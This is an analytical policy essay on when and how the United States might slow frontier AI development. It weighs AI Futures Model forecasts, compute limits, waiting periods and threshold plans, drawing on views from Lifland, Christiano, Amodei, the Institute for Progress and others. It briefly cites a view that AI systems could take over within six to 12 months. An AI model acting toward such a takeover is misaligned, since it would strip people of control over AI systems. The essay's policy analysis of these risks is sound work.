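Most of the entries marked M come from the AI Futures Model, and its settings reflect the judgement of very few people. For the August proposals, the group ran it with the median parameters of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Lifland's example in the group's online policy explorer starts from parameters labelled "eli-adjusted". The sixfold estimate in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* comes from a modified version of the same model. Agreement among these results is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

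The forecasts have also changed a great deal. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. About three months later, the AI Futures Project said that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029. By November the group thought full automation of AI research would probably come in 2027. A government planning to slow down a year before the Automated Coder would have had to move its date years later, then years earlier.

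Evidence from inside AI companies hasn't settled whether the forecasts are too fast or too slow. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than implied by extrapolations of METR's data or by *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project's leaders published before their current model. But Mowshowitz says that METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic puts AI several months ahead of that scenario. Both could be right, because AI might greatly speed up a company's research while failing at long tasks on its own.

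Neither comparison tests how progress responds to a limit, which is the part of the model that matters most here. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is too short for us to learn much from it.

The measures could rank differently under other models of AI development. If only computing power for experiments leads to better methods, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, barring new AI models from research would gain no time.

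The general pattern for compute limits is more reliable than the size of their effects. A limit that slows every step by the same factor adds most of the time early if later steps would otherwise be faster than earlier ones. If progress doesn't accelerate, the limit adds time evenly. The case for waiting periods depends on a stronger assumption, that new models cause much of the acceleration.

### When to begin

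Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in December, wanted an immediate pause to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. Under this proposal, companies would resume only if talks on an international slowdown failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China. In August, some of the group's members had thought slowing aggressively was already clearly good, while others had considered it neutral or only weakly good.

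Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also wants a pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and that he would keep the pause until alignment and security are much better.

Amodei wants to begin slowing now but opposes a pause. He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are very large, and that companies can build it safely. He now believes they also need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he hopes to keep the lead over China as large as possible to leave time for this.

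The Institute for Progress would prepare now and slow down only if automated research passed a danger threshold. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue that good preparation might let the United States manage the risks while AI advances faster and spreads more widely than it does today. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set five conditions for any measure. It should:

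- target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears;
- avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

A pause today would fail the third condition if the danger turned out to be small. But people who don't expect a fast takeoff also have reason to prepare. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns that without preparation, a political backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers.

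Much of the dispute is about facts, especially how much AI will speed up its own development. If Naam is right that this feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, there may be years to prepare. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a government that starts by building institutions may not finish in time. Mowshowitz puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is no good if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

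The best time to start slowing also depends on how long safety work will take. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Amodei must believe that competent operations and moderate caution are enough. If so, a domestic slowdown of a year or two might be enough, and companies could spend much of it working with capable models. If the work takes many years, as Lifland expects, no American lead is long enough. Slowing now would then mainly be a way to get an international agreement, and the capability level at which it starts would matter less.

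The best time for the US to slow down depends partly on how much China relies on American AI. If an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, as ChinaTalk argues, the US can start a moderate slowdown now and still have some time left for a later one. If China would continue at full speed, a month of slowing now would use up about as much of the American lead as a month of slowing later, which strengthens the case for saving the time for later.

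The last disagreement is about whether a government could act quickly once it saw danger, as the Institute for Progress's plan requires. In the five-step example, a company without limits would finish two steps in the first 12 months after the Automated Coder, and three in the first 14. If officials needed 14 months to confirm the danger and act, they would have six weeks left before AI surpassed top experts at nearly all cognitive work. A threshold plan therefore needs rules that take effect automatically, or thresholds low enough to be reached well before the Automated Coder arrives.
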